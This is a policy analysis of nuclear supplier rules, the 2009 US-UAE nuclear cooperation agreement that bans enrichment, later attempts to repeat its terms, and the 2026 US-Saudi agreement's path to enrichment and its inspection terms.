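As the Arms Control Association notes, the guidelines are non-binding. They set out what governments "should" do, and each government applies them through its own export licences. The July 2026 US agreement with Saudi Arabia departs from them by not requiring an Additional Protocol.

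A buyer's promises are also hard to enforce if it leaves the NPT, because its comprehensive safeguards agreement would lapse. The guidelines therefore call for the buyer to promise in advance that it would accept a new agreement. Pierre Goldschmidt (2011), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed a firmer arrangement, in which suppliers would sell only to plants already covered by a back-up agreement that would take effect when the first one ended. He also wanted the non-nuclear-weapon states in the group that already ran such plants to sign back-up agreements first, as an example.

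### Who resisted, and on what grounds

Mark Hibbs (2011), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the result a patchwork compromise. Some members had mainly wanted to stop the spread of know-how, while others feared discrimination by the few countries that do nearly all commercial fuel processing.

Canada's objection was mainly commercial. As a large uranium exporter, it wanted to keep the option of selling enriched uranium. Black-box terms allowed this because a company that buys a sealed plant can still sell its output. Australia and Kazakhstan had the same commercial interest. South Africa, another uranium producer, defended the right to enrich when it negotiated the GNEP statement. The final guidelines gave members with these concerns some reassurance, since the special terms for enrichment "may not abrogate the rights" of a state that meets the criteria.

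Argentina and Brazil had a more specific problem, because neither had signed an Additional Protocol. Since 1991 they had inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, ABACC, alongside the IAEA. Brazil argued that these inspections already gave more assurance than ordinary safeguards. It also said that a protocol would be costly, would hamper its nuclear industry and would demand more of non-nuclear-weapon states while the nuclear powers neglected their own promise to disarm.

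The suppliers accommodated Argentina and Brazil by allowing an interim alternative to the Additional Protocol. A recipient must have a protocol or, "pending this", be applying suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's Board. In *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich defend the exception, arguing that the group did not treat the regional system as equal to a protocol, but trusted two countries that already had the technology and a clean record under mutual inspection. Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body, so this is partly an insider's justification.

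Their own account also shows that the exception limits what the IAEA can verify. Without an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude only that declared material in Argentina and Brazil has stayed in peaceful use, not that there is no undeclared material. "Pending this" implies that both countries will eventually sign, but there is no deadline, and in 2026 the United States was still urging them to sign.

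### Whether the proposal set off a rush to enrich

Critics often argue that Bush's proposal backfired. If exporters were about to divide the world permanently into holders and customers, a country that might one day want an enrichment plant had a reason to claim holder status before they did. Several countries did declare an interest in enrichment in the following years.

| Country | Interest in enrichment | What it built |
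|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Building a plant at Resende before the speech | Opened the plant in 2006 |
| South Korea | Had shown interest before the speech | Nothing |
| Argentina | Announced in 2006 that it would revive its old plant at Pilcaniyeu | Restored it on a small scale |
| Australia | Held a government review of nuclear power in 2006 that considered enrichment | Nothing |
| Canada | Sought room for a plant, apparently with success, by 2008 | Nothing |
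| South Africa | Included enrichment in its nuclear policy of 2008 | Nothing |
| Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Insisted on keeping the right in 2007 | No plant, but both bought shares in the Angarsk centre |

Brazil and South Korea do not support the charge, because their interest in enrichment predates the proposal. The timing fits the other countries better, and Argentina is the strongest example because it spent money to return to a technology it had abandoned. But the price of uranium also rose more than tenfold between 2003 and 2007, and many governments were planning new reactors, so a uranium-mining country might have considered enrichment in those years even without the US proposal.

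The proposal more clearly changed how countries talked about their rights. Before 2004, Canada and Australia had little reason to insist on being allowed to enrich. In 2007, they and others got an American-led partnership to state that no country was giving up that right. Kazakhstan was among them, a few months after co-founding the Angarsk centre, whose charter, by one account, requires members to forgo enrichment at home. It may have objected less to having no plant than to signing away the option in a document written by the existing holders.

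Declaring an interest in enrichment also took little time or money, whereas a "full-scale, functioning" plant would have taken years and a great deal of money, which may be why the declarations led to so little. The two countries on the list that now enrich both had the technology before Bush made his proposal, so it did not create a new enriching state.

### The record of supplier restraint

Defenders of the American effort can point out that no supplier has openly sold an enrichment plant to a new state since 2004. Urenco's centrifuges went to the United States and France, which already had enrichment industries. Neither Iran nor North Korea bought openly from a member of the suppliers' group. Iran built its programme on Khan's designs, and North Korea, another of his customers, showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant in 2010.

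This is a real achievement for the exporters, but it is hard to credit much of it to Bush's speech, because suppliers had been cautious for decades. In 1976, after India had made a bomb with reprocessing technology supplied for peaceful purposes, President Ford called for a three-year halt to such transfers. He and Jimmy Carter persuaded France and Germany to cancel sales of reprocessing technology to Pakistan, South Korea and Brazil. Jonas and colleagues say one of the group's tasks in 2011 was to write down what suppliers were already doing.

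The lack of sales may also be due to low demand. A country with few reactors can buy enrichment from Urenco or Russia more cheaply than it can enrich uranium itself. Governments handle export requests in private, so it is unclear whether any newcomer has asked for a plant since 2004 and been refused.

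## The 2009 agreement in which the UAE gave up enrichment

In 2009, five years after Bush asked exporters to withhold enrichment technology from newcomers, the United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in which it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. No American partner had accepted such an obligation in this kind of agreement before. The UAE now runs four power reactors on imported fuel. American officials hoped that other countries would accept the same terms, which became known as the "gold standard", but so far only Taiwan has.

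### How a 123 agreement works

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can sell it reactors, major reactor components or reactor fuel. The first of these "123 agreements" was with Turkey in 1955, according to Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements*. By 2026 the United States had 26, according to DW's *US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). An agreement allows exports but does not require them, and the exporter still needs a licence.

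The Arms Control Association lists nine conditions that the law sets. Most of them concern American exports and whatever the partner makes with them. The partner must keep these under safeguards permanently, protect them physically, use them for no military purpose and ask the United States before passing them on. A partner without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its exports back. The partner also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material obtained or produced under the agreement.

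This last condition is the closest the law comes to a ban on enrichment, and it applies only to certain material. If a partner bought uranium from Kazakhstan and enriched it in a plant with no American technology, section 123 would not require it to get US permission. The nine conditions don't include the Additional Protocol either, but under the defence authorisation act for 2020, a president who leaves it out of a new agreement has to justify the decision to Congress.

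Congress then has 90 days to review the text, 30 of them in the foreign affairs committees. If it does nothing, the agreement can take effect. To block it, both houses have to pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. The president can also waive one of the nine conditions, but then Congress has to vote to approve the agreement. Only days of "continuous session" count towards the 90, so the review of the UAE agreement lasted from 21 May to 17 October 2009.

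### The text of the undertaking

The UAE said in a March 2008 white paper that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing and rely on long-term foreign supply. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement with the UAE on 15 January 2009, days before leaving office, but never sent it to Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The two governments then reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban, according to a memorandum to President Obama from Hillary Clinton and Steven Chu, his secretaries of state and energy. The governments signed the new version on 21 May. It entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

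Article 7 of the agreement, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), says that the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants for enrichment, reprocessing, making heavy water or fabricating fuel that contains plutonium. The UAE also may not engage in activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing. This wording appears to rule out research as well as industrial plants, a point the IAEA's experts had left open in 2005. A witness described the provision as "not merely a pledge" in testimony to a committee, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331*.

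Article 7 applies only within the UAE's territory. The UAE could therefore buy a share in a foreign enrichment plant, as Iran did in Eurodif, without breaching the article.

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and require the return of American equipment and material, for which it would pay the market price. If the violation was not deliberate, the United States must try to give the UAE a chance to correct it. In "exceptional circumstances" of proliferation concern, the United States can also order the removal of enriched uranium or plutonium covered by the agreement, even if the UAE has done nothing wrong.

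The agreement lasts 30 years, to December 2039, but the ban in Article 7 could last longer. It stays in force after the agreement ends for as long as material, equipment or components covered by the agreement's main controls remain in the UAE and are still usable.

The UAE also put the ban into its own law. Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009, which created the country's nuclear regulator, prohibits developing, building or operating enrichment and reprocessing plants. The government could repeal this law by itself, but changing Article 7 requires American consent.

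The agreement also set inspection conditions. The UAE had to bring its Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports, which no earlier American agreement had required. It also had to end its Small Quantities Protocol, which spares countries with very little nuclear material most routine inspections. The IAEA's Board approved the UAE's Additional Protocol in March 2009, and it entered into force in December 2010. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, November 2026) reported that the UAE had received the broader conclusion, the agency's highest safeguards assurance, for the fourth year.

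Congress cared about inspections and export controls because of the UAE's record. Khan's deputy had shipped centrifuge parts through Dubai. Stein (2009) listed lax export controls, relations with Iran and human rights among the lingering American concerns, but thought Congress was unlikely to reject the agreement.

### The clause on equal terms

The UAE accepted stricter terms than its neighbours had, but obtained some protection in case one of them later got a better deal. In a minute that forms part of the agreement, the United States confirms that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in its civil nuclear agreements with other non-nuclear-weapon states in the region.

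The remedy is much weaker than that sentence suggests. If another state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details of them and then for consultations on "the possibility of amending" its own agreement. The United States has to consult but can refuse to amend the agreement, and Article 7 continues to bind the UAE until the United States agrees to a change.

The clause also leaves it unclear what would count as better terms. The Obama administration told Congress that it had modelled the clause on one in the 1981 agreement with Egypt, and that the UAE was the first partner to give up enrichment, which implies that Egypt had not. On a strict reading, then, the UAE's terms were less favourable than Egypt's when it signed. Neither government seems to have treated this as a reason to reopen the agreement, which suggests that they meant the clause to cover future concessions.

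### Barakah and its fuel

On 27 December 2009, ten days after the agreement entered into force, the UAE ordered four reactors from a consortium led by the South Korean utility KEPCO for about $20 billion. KEPCO had beaten a French bid and an American-Japanese one. The United States still had a say in the sale because the Korean design uses technology of American origin, which made a 123 agreement essential (Mills, 2026, *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal*). American companies supplied components and services, and the US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion.

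The plant, at Barakah on the Gulf coast, has a capacity of 5,600 megawatts. Its first reactor began commercial operation in April 2021 and its fourth in September 2024. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Company (ENEC), its state-owned developer, says the plant supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity, and the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat gave the same figure in 2026.

ENEC spread its fuel purchases widely. In 2012 it signed six contracts worth about $3 billion in total, to cover 15 years:

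| Supplier | What it agreed to provide |
|---|---|
| Uranium One (Canada) | Natural uranium |
| Rio Tinto (Britain) | Natural uranium |
| ConverDyn (United States) | Conversion to hexafluoride |
| Urenco | Enrichment |
| Areva (France) | Natural uranium, conversion and enrichment |
| Tenex (Russia) | Natural uranium, conversion and enrichment |

With three companies enriching its uranium, ENEC could lose one without shutting the plant. But it depended on KEPCO's fuel subsidiary for all its finished fuel assemblies, which the IAEA fuel bank does not supply. ENEC began to reduce this dependence in July 2025 by ordering assemblies from the French company Framatome as part of a plan to diversify its supply, according to Gulf Today's *ENEC, Framatome sign nuclear fuel supply deal* (2025).

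The American guarantee behind these contracts is modest. The United States promises to "endeavor" to take the steps "necessary and feasible" for a reliable fuel supply, whereas Urenco's founders can insist that the company fill their orders. A more useful provision for the UAE requires limits on its fuel imports to take account of its decision not to enrich, which gives it a good case for keeping a reserve. The UAE can also send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, but it needs American consent to take back any plutonium.

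Secure fuel contracts do not protect a nuclear plant from attack. A drone attacked Barakah in May 2026, after weeks of Iranian drone and missile strikes on the UAE. The UAE blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq, and Grossi called the attack a "serious compromise of nuclear safety", according to Arab News' *IAEA* (2026).

### Whether the agreement changed the UAE's behaviour

The agreement seems mostly to have recorded a choice the UAE had already made. The white paper came out 14 months before the signing, and the agreement's preamble cites it. Article 4 describes the renunciation as the UAE's "voluntary decision", and the country had no enrichment programme to close.

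Giving up enrichment also cost the UAE little money. On the earlier figures for a large reactor, Barakah needs roughly 420,000 SWU a year, about a fortieth of Urenco's capacity. Enriching uranium in a national plant of that size would probably have cost much more per SWU than buying from Urenco, Areva or Tenex. Such a plant could also have made nearly eighty significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year, so the UAE gave up a great deal of potential latency.

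The prospect of a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States may well have influenced the UAE's policy of giving up enrichment, even though the policy came first. When the UAE wrote its white paper, it knew that it would want American technology, or a supplier that used it, and that Washington opposed new enrichment plants. The following month, it signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with the United States. It is hard to know how much the prospect of an agreement mattered, because the Emirati government was worried about its reputation after the Khan affair and so had its own reasons to give up enrichment.

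The agreement's clearest effect was to make the choice harder to reverse. A government can withdraw a policy paper in a day, but since 2009 the UAE would have had to break a binding promise to the United States, which it relies on for much of its defence. The formal penalty, removal of American parts, is less convincing because taking them out of working Korean-built reactors that supply a quarter of the UAE's electricity would be slow and extremely disruptive. A threat to stop supplying American parts and services would be more believable.

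The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran put the first serious strain on the agreement, because it allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich. The embassy responded that the UAE's position had not changed, and the country did not start enriching. The UAE could make little use of the equal-terms clause, because the Iran deal was not an agreement for the United States to supply nuclear technology.

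### Attempts to repeat the terms

Obama told Congress in 2009 that the agreement could "serve as a model for other countries in the region". None of the three later negotiations described below produced another binding renunciation in the Middle East.

| Partner | Position on enrichment | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Legally binding renunciation, 2014 | Closed its last reactor in 2025 |
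| Vietnam | Statement in the preamble only, 2014 | Cancelled its reactor plans in 2016, then revived them in 2024 |
| Jordan | Refused to renounce | No 123 agreement; cancelled a Russian reactor project in 2018 |

Taiwan was the least able to refuse. It depends on the United States for arms and had American-supplied reactors to keep running. The United States had also forced it to end secret work towards a bomb in the 1970s and again in 1988. Taiwan accepted the ban in an agreement that took effect in June 2014 and has no expiry date. As in the UAE's case, it made permanent a restriction that Taiwan was already observing.

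Vietnam signed its agreement in May 2014. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* explains that Vietnam renounces enrichment only in the preamble, which is not legally binding. Its binding obligation covers only material it receives under the agreement, the minimum American law requires of every partner. If Vietnam built a plant to enrich uranium from elsewhere, it would go back on its stated intention but would not break the agreement.

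Jordan wanted to mine its own uranium and did not want to rule out enriching it one day. Its officials argued that the NPT gave Jordan the right to enrich and that it should not have to give up that right to get American reactors. The talks with the United States stalled, and in 2013 Jordan chose Russia to build two reactors. Russia did not ask it to renounce enrichment. The project collapsed five years later over its financing.

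The equal-terms clause probably made Washington less flexible with Jordan than with Vietnam. The clause covers only the Middle East, so weaker terms for Vietnam did not affect the UAE agreement, but weaker terms for Jordan would have entitled the UAE to ask for consultations.

### The dispute over a uniform standard

These results came from a disagreement in the Obama administration over whether to demand the ban from every country. In 2010, a State Department spokesman had called the UAE's terms the "gold standard". According to press accounts at the time, the department's arms control officials leaned towards a uniform rule, while the Energy Department wanted to decide country by country. In January 2012, Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, and Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress that the administration would proceed case by case.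 The administration reviewed the policy again over the next two years and kept it.

Supporters of a uniform rule argued that once one country had secured an agreement without the ban, every later partner would ask for the same, and countries that had already accepted the ban would feel cheated. They also thought American cooperation was valuable enough for partners to make a concession in return, and that the United States could hardly press France or Russia to demand the ban if it did not do so itself. Many members of Congress agreed. In 2011 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would have required Congress to vote in favour of any agreement without the ban, but it never became law.

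The other side argued that the United States no longer dominated the reactor market, so a country that disliked American terms could buy from a supplier that asked for less. Washington would then lose the sale along with the consent rights and controls that come with every 123 agreement. The reactor industry made the same case to Congress. Officials also argued that a blanket demand would offend governments that had no plans to enrich but objected to signing away what they saw as a treaty right, as several had in the GNEP negotiations. They thought a political statement or a long fuel contract would achieve as much in some cases.

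Jordan's turn to Russia supports the market argument. But the Russian reactors were never built, and Jordan has no enrichment plant, so the refusal did no visible harm to non-proliferation. Vietnam has no enrichment plant either, and the United States kept its consent rights there. Neither country has yet run a power reactor, so both are poor tests of what a binding ban would add.

The supporters of a uniform rule were right about the effect of exceptions, though the effect took longer to appear than they feared. Congress has continued to favour gold-standard terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, and members often use the phrase to mean the Additional Protocol as well as the ban. But in July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that requires neither.

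### The equal-terms clause since July 2026

The UAE's clause was written for bargains like the Saudi agreement, but the UAE is not publicly known to have invoked it. Claims that it has are weakly supported. Kikar HaShabbat wrote that the UAE was demanding to reopen its agreement, but quoted no Emirati official. Its account of the clause came from Nour Eid, an independent researcher in Paris, who had told DW that the UAE reserved the right to renegotiate if a neighbour got a more flexible deal. Having that right is not evidence that the UAE has asked to renegotiate.

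Some accounts also overstate the UAE's right to renegotiate. Ganapathy, in *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, says it comes from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act and applies if any country gets a weaker agreement, but it is a term of the UAE's own agreement and applies only to agreements with countries in the Middle East. She does not expect the UAE to renegotiate immediately, but thinks it would react if Saudi Arabia actually moved towards enrichment.

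Official Emirati statements have been about other subjects. The UAE's delegation went to the IAEA's General Conference in September 2026 to discuss safety, safeguards, waste and small reactors. *UAE advances nuclear regulatory cooperation at IAEA General Conference* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, does not mention enrichment. The government could still have raised the matter privately, and the clause does not require a request to be public.

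Whether the clause applies yet is also debatable. In mid-November 2026 the Saudi agreement was still awaiting approval in Washington, according to the Times of Israel article *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. The United States could argue that it has not "accorded" Saudi Arabia anything until the agreement takes effect. Even then, the UAE might not learn all the terms. The Arms Control Association reports that two side letters to the Saudi agreement remain classified, and the clause entitles the UAE only to details that American law and the Saudi agreement allow the United States to disclose.

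If the UAE asked for an amendment, the president would have to send the new text to Congress, where many members already object to the Saudi terms. If Washington refused, the UAE could complain that the United States had broken its assurance of equal treatment, but that breach would not let it terminate the agreement. Ending the agreement another way would not lift the ban as long as American parts and material remained at Barakah.

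The UAE has good reasons to wait before invoking its claim to equal treatment. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, and under its agreement with the United States it could not get one from there before a two-year joint study. The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant has all the fuel it needs, and until the UAE invokes the claim, it can use it as leverage in talks with Washington on other matters.

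## The 2026 US–Saudi agreement and South Korea's path to enrichment

For more than a decade Saudi Arabia refused the terms that the UAE accepted in 2009, and in 2026 the United States stopped asking for them. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the two governments signed in July sets out steps by which they could agree to build a Saudi enrichment plant, but it doesn't itself provide one. South Korea has had a conditional route to enrichment since 2015. The United States long opposed South Korea using that route, but changed its position in November 2025.

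### From buying fuel to wanting the full cycle

In 2008 Saudi Arabia seemed to be taking the same course as the UAE. It signed a nonbinding memorandum with the United States in which it said it intended to rely on the world market for fuel "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026). By 2019 the Saudi energy minister wanted "the full cycle", from producing uranium to enriching and using it, and in 2023 he said the country also planned to export fuel.

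Saudi Arabia has no power reactor that could use the fuel. It plans to build two 1,400-megawatt reactors on the Gulf coast, near the borders with Qatar and the UAE. Chinese, French, Russian and South Korean companies have bid to build them, but the government has extended the bidding several times. Based on the earlier figures for a large reactor, the two would need about 211,000 SWU a year, just over 1% of Urenco's capacity. An enrichment plant of that size could also make nearly forty significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year. Local uranium ore is also a weak reason to build such a plant. The Arms Control Association cites a survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency which found that Saudi deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

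Other governments worry about a Saudi plant mainly because of what Saudi leaders have said about Iran. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that his country did not want a bomb, but if Iran developed one, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". He repeated the point in 2023, and two foreign ministers have made similar remarks. Saudi Arabia's official policy is still that its nuclear programme is peaceful, and there is no evidence that the country has broken the NPT.

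The Obama administration opened talks with Saudi Arabia on a 123 agreement in 2012. They stalled over enrichment and the Additional Protocol, and stalled again under Trump and Biden. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* reported that Saudi officials wanted the United States to build them an enrichment plant, and proposed deferring the question for about ten years while keeping the option open. In 2023 the Biden administration was reportedly considering an American-run plant as part of a bargain in which Saudi Arabia would recognise Israel. The second Trump administration dropped the earlier American conditions on both enrichment and the Additional Protocol.

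### What the published text allows

Under the agreement, uranium that the United States supplies, or that Saudi Arabia produces with American equipment, "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing". They can agree to this only after a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study, which starts as soon as the agreement takes effect. (Conversion turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use.) The study is to examine whether enrichment could be commercially feasible in the two countries, which technologies might suit Saudi Arabia, how much those technologies would add to proliferation risk and how well the IAEA could safeguard them. The governments would then consult on transferring any technology and on the approvals needed.

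If they went ahead with American technology, the plant could enrich uranium to 5%. They would have to complete another study, on the more highly enriched fuel that some advanced reactors use, before going above 5%, up to 20%. Enriching uranium to 5% takes about 71% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about nine tenths.

The agreement does not oblige the United States to transfer anything for enrichment, a point also made in an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*. But some technology could be transferred before any decision on a plant. i24NEWS's *'The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons'*, summarising Trump's letter to Congress, reports that the agreement permits transfers of sensitive nuclear technology to support the study but rules out transfers of "restricted data",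 a class of American nuclear secrets. Jane Darby Menton of the Carnegie Endowment presumes that this class includes enrichment technology (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). If she is right, Saudi participants in the study could see much less than the word "sensitive" suggests, and the governments would need a further legal arrangement to share centrifuge designs.

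Trump has insisted that "There will be no enrichment of material!" This is accurate only in that the agreement does not itself authorise an enrichment plant. Every 123 agreement gives the United States a say over enriching the material it covers. As Menton notes, these agreements don't usually spell out how a partner might obtain consent, and it is odd to do so for a country without a reactor. She doubts that the study could find a good commercial reason for a Saudi plant. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is "no reason in the near term" for one.

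The timing also makes an early plant unlikely. If the agreement took effect in mid-December 2026, the study would end no sooner than December 2028, a month before Trump leaves office, so his successor would probably have to decide whether to consent. The agreement runs for 30 years, and either government can end it on a year's notice. The main controls would continue to apply afterwards for as long as the material and equipment they cover remained in either country, unless both governments agreed that these no longer mattered for safeguards.

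### Inspections at covered sites

Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but a Small Quantities Protocol suspended most of the agreement's procedures until 2024. The country has refused to adopt an Additional Protocol. American nuclear cooperation agreements cover 51 countries with an Additional Protocol in force and only two without one, Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. These figures come from *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that opposes the deal.

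Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States in place of the protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and its Board would have to approve it before any cooperation could begin. The safeguards agreement requires all enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the nuclear agreement, along with related research, to take place at "covered sites". Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites, a description of each building, details of its nuclear imports from the United States and a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. It must update this information every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take environmental samples.

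These powers resemble the Additional Protocol's at covered sites but add very little elsewhere. Mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs by itself appear to fall outside the agreement, so the IAEA might not know how much uranium ore the country had. Inspectors would also have no clear right to visit an undeclared site. If samples from a covered plant suggested secret work in another town, the agency could ask to go there under the protocol. Under the bilateral agreement, the two governments promise to consult the agency "without delay" about how to settle any question that access to the covered site leaves unresolved.

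This gap matters in Saudi Arabia because the press has reported a possible undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah and a uranium ore mill built with Chinese help. The government declined to comment on the first report and denied the second. Neither report proves wrongdoing, but the protocol helps inspectors check allegations of this kind.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the inspection terms satisfactory. He has spoken of "added layers of very stringent verification" and briefed Democratic senators on the agreement in early December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). His view deserves weight because his inspectors would do the work, and the terms do look strict for the sites they cover. But the critics' main objection is about places the terms don't cover. Without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could not draw the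 broader conclusion about Saudi Arabia that it has drawn about the UAE, even if inspectors found no problems at the covered sites.

One early criticism was based on a mistake about who would carry out the inspections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. signs nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026), which carried a Washington Post report based on three unnamed people, reported that American teams would carry out the sensitive inspections. Richard Nephew, who advised Obama and Biden on the Middle East, objected that nobody in Washington would accept Russian inspections of Iran as a substitute for the IAEA's. The agreement's text assigns the work to the IAEA, so the comparison loses most of its force.

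### The side letters and what the press has reported

Two classified side letters went to Congress with the agreement. Much of what newspapers have reported about enrichment is not in the published text, so it may reflect these letters, the negotiators' intentions or a misunderstanding.

| Subject | Published text | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who would run an enrichment plant | The governments would work out "arrangements and procedures" later | American companies would control it |
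| Saudi access to the technology | No restricted data; sensitive technology only for the study or by written agreement | A "black box" that Saudi staff could not open |
| What happens if the study finds against a plant | No waiting period | After ten years Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another country |
| Choice of suppliers | Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" | A side letter gives American companies exclusive rights |

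The ten-year wait reported by the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the Arms Control Association, could be either a loophole or a Saudi concession. The NPT does not forbid Saudi Arabia to enrich, and the agreement's requirement for written consent applies to uranium with an American connection. A promise to wait ten years before enriching any other uranium would therefore restrict Saudi Arabia more than the consent clause does, and would resemble the pause that Brookings had proposed. After the ten years, though, a Saudi plant built without US involvement would presumably fall outside the bilateral safeguards, leaving inspectors with only the basic agreement to rely on.

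In September, Democratic senators and two Republicans, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, asked the administration to declassify the letters, and it refused. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat who has read them, said there was "no reason they should be secret". While the letters remain classified, nobody outside the government can judge whether a promise to keep the technology sealed exists, or whom it binds.

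### A sealed plant on Saudi soil

Under black-box supply, the host gets enriched uranium without learning how to make the centrifuges. The United States has never provided enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Finding a supplier could be difficult. Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses European centrifuges, and Urenco's founding governments can veto their export. This may be why the study is to consider technologies that still need development or demonstration in the United States.

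The Arms Control Association describes several ways in which know-how could leak even if the machines were sealed. Saudi experts might pick it up during the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical information to license the plant, and the government would have to describe the plant to the IAEA. None of this would amount to a set of drawings, and a regulator would have far less access than A. Q. Khan had at Almelo. But leaked knowledge is most useful for building a secret plant, and the bilateral safeguards are weakest at undeclared sites. An Additional Protocol would make a leak less dangerous by giving inspectors a better chance of finding such a plant.

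Seizure is a separate danger, because a host that took over a working plant could misuse the machines without understanding them. A plant sized for the two planned reactors could turn uranium enriched to 4% into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in about three days, plus the time to re-pipe the cascades. The expulsion of American staff would alert the United States at once, but it would then have to choose between accepting the loss and attacking a plant it had built. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, sees a similar case in Iran, to which the United States supplied nuclear technology under the shah. He told a House hearing that nobody could know who would rule Saudi Arabia in ten years, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

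Others might also attack the plant. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers who attributed more than 1,200 missile and rocket attacks on Saudi energy and government sites between February and May 2026 to Iran and its allies. Menton adds that Iran, whose own enrichment plants Israel and the United States have bombed, might retaliate by attacking a Saudi one.

Defenders of the black box can fairly argue that an American-run plant would be much safer than a Saudi-run one, but this supports the agreement only if Saudi Arabia would otherwise get its own plant. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment technology, and there is no public sign that anyone has offered it any, so without the agreement it would probably have no plant for some years.

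### The administration's case

Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its nuclear programme with China or Russia. Both would gladly sell it reactors, and neither usually asks for the assurances that the United States does. A programme built with the United States would be subject to American controls, including a veto over reprocessing and over transferring equipment to others.

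This is a good reason to want a 123 agreement, but a weaker one for including a path to enrichment. FDD found no public evidence that China or Russia had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment or conversion. Russia's state company Rosatom prefers to sell fuel for the life of a reactor, so it has a commercial reason to discourage customers from making their own. The administration could answer that the Saudis would not have signed without the path, and their record of refusals makes that plausible. But they also had Chinese and Russian bids for years and accepted neither, so they may have wanted an American agreement more than the administration thought.

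The administration also expects the deal to help American industry. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and well-paid jobs from a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. The most likely winner is Westinghouse, a Canadian-owned company whose AP1000 reactors would make up a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. However, the two governments can add foreign companies to the list of qualified suppliers. The Bush administration made similar claims for its agreement with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that deal was completed in 2008. American fuel companies could also lose a customer if Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant.

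Some supporters go further and argue that the world will soon be short of fuel if governments carry out their plans for new reactors, so it would be better for enrichment to spread under American control. A shortage would justify more enrichment capacity, but it does little to explain why that capacity should be in Saudi Arabia. The most obvious place for it is the United States, which will bar Russian reactor fuel after 2028 and cannot yet meet its own needs.

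The administration is right about the law. The State Department said in The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026) that the draft contained every term American law requires. Section 123 does not require a partner to give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol, and in November 2025 the administration sent Congress the required report on leaving the protocol out. Menton also accepts the supporters' point that the "gold standard" is a misleading test, since only two of the 26 agreements in force meet it. Critics, few of whom dispute these points, object that the legal minimum is too low for a country whose leader has talked of matching an Iranian bomb.

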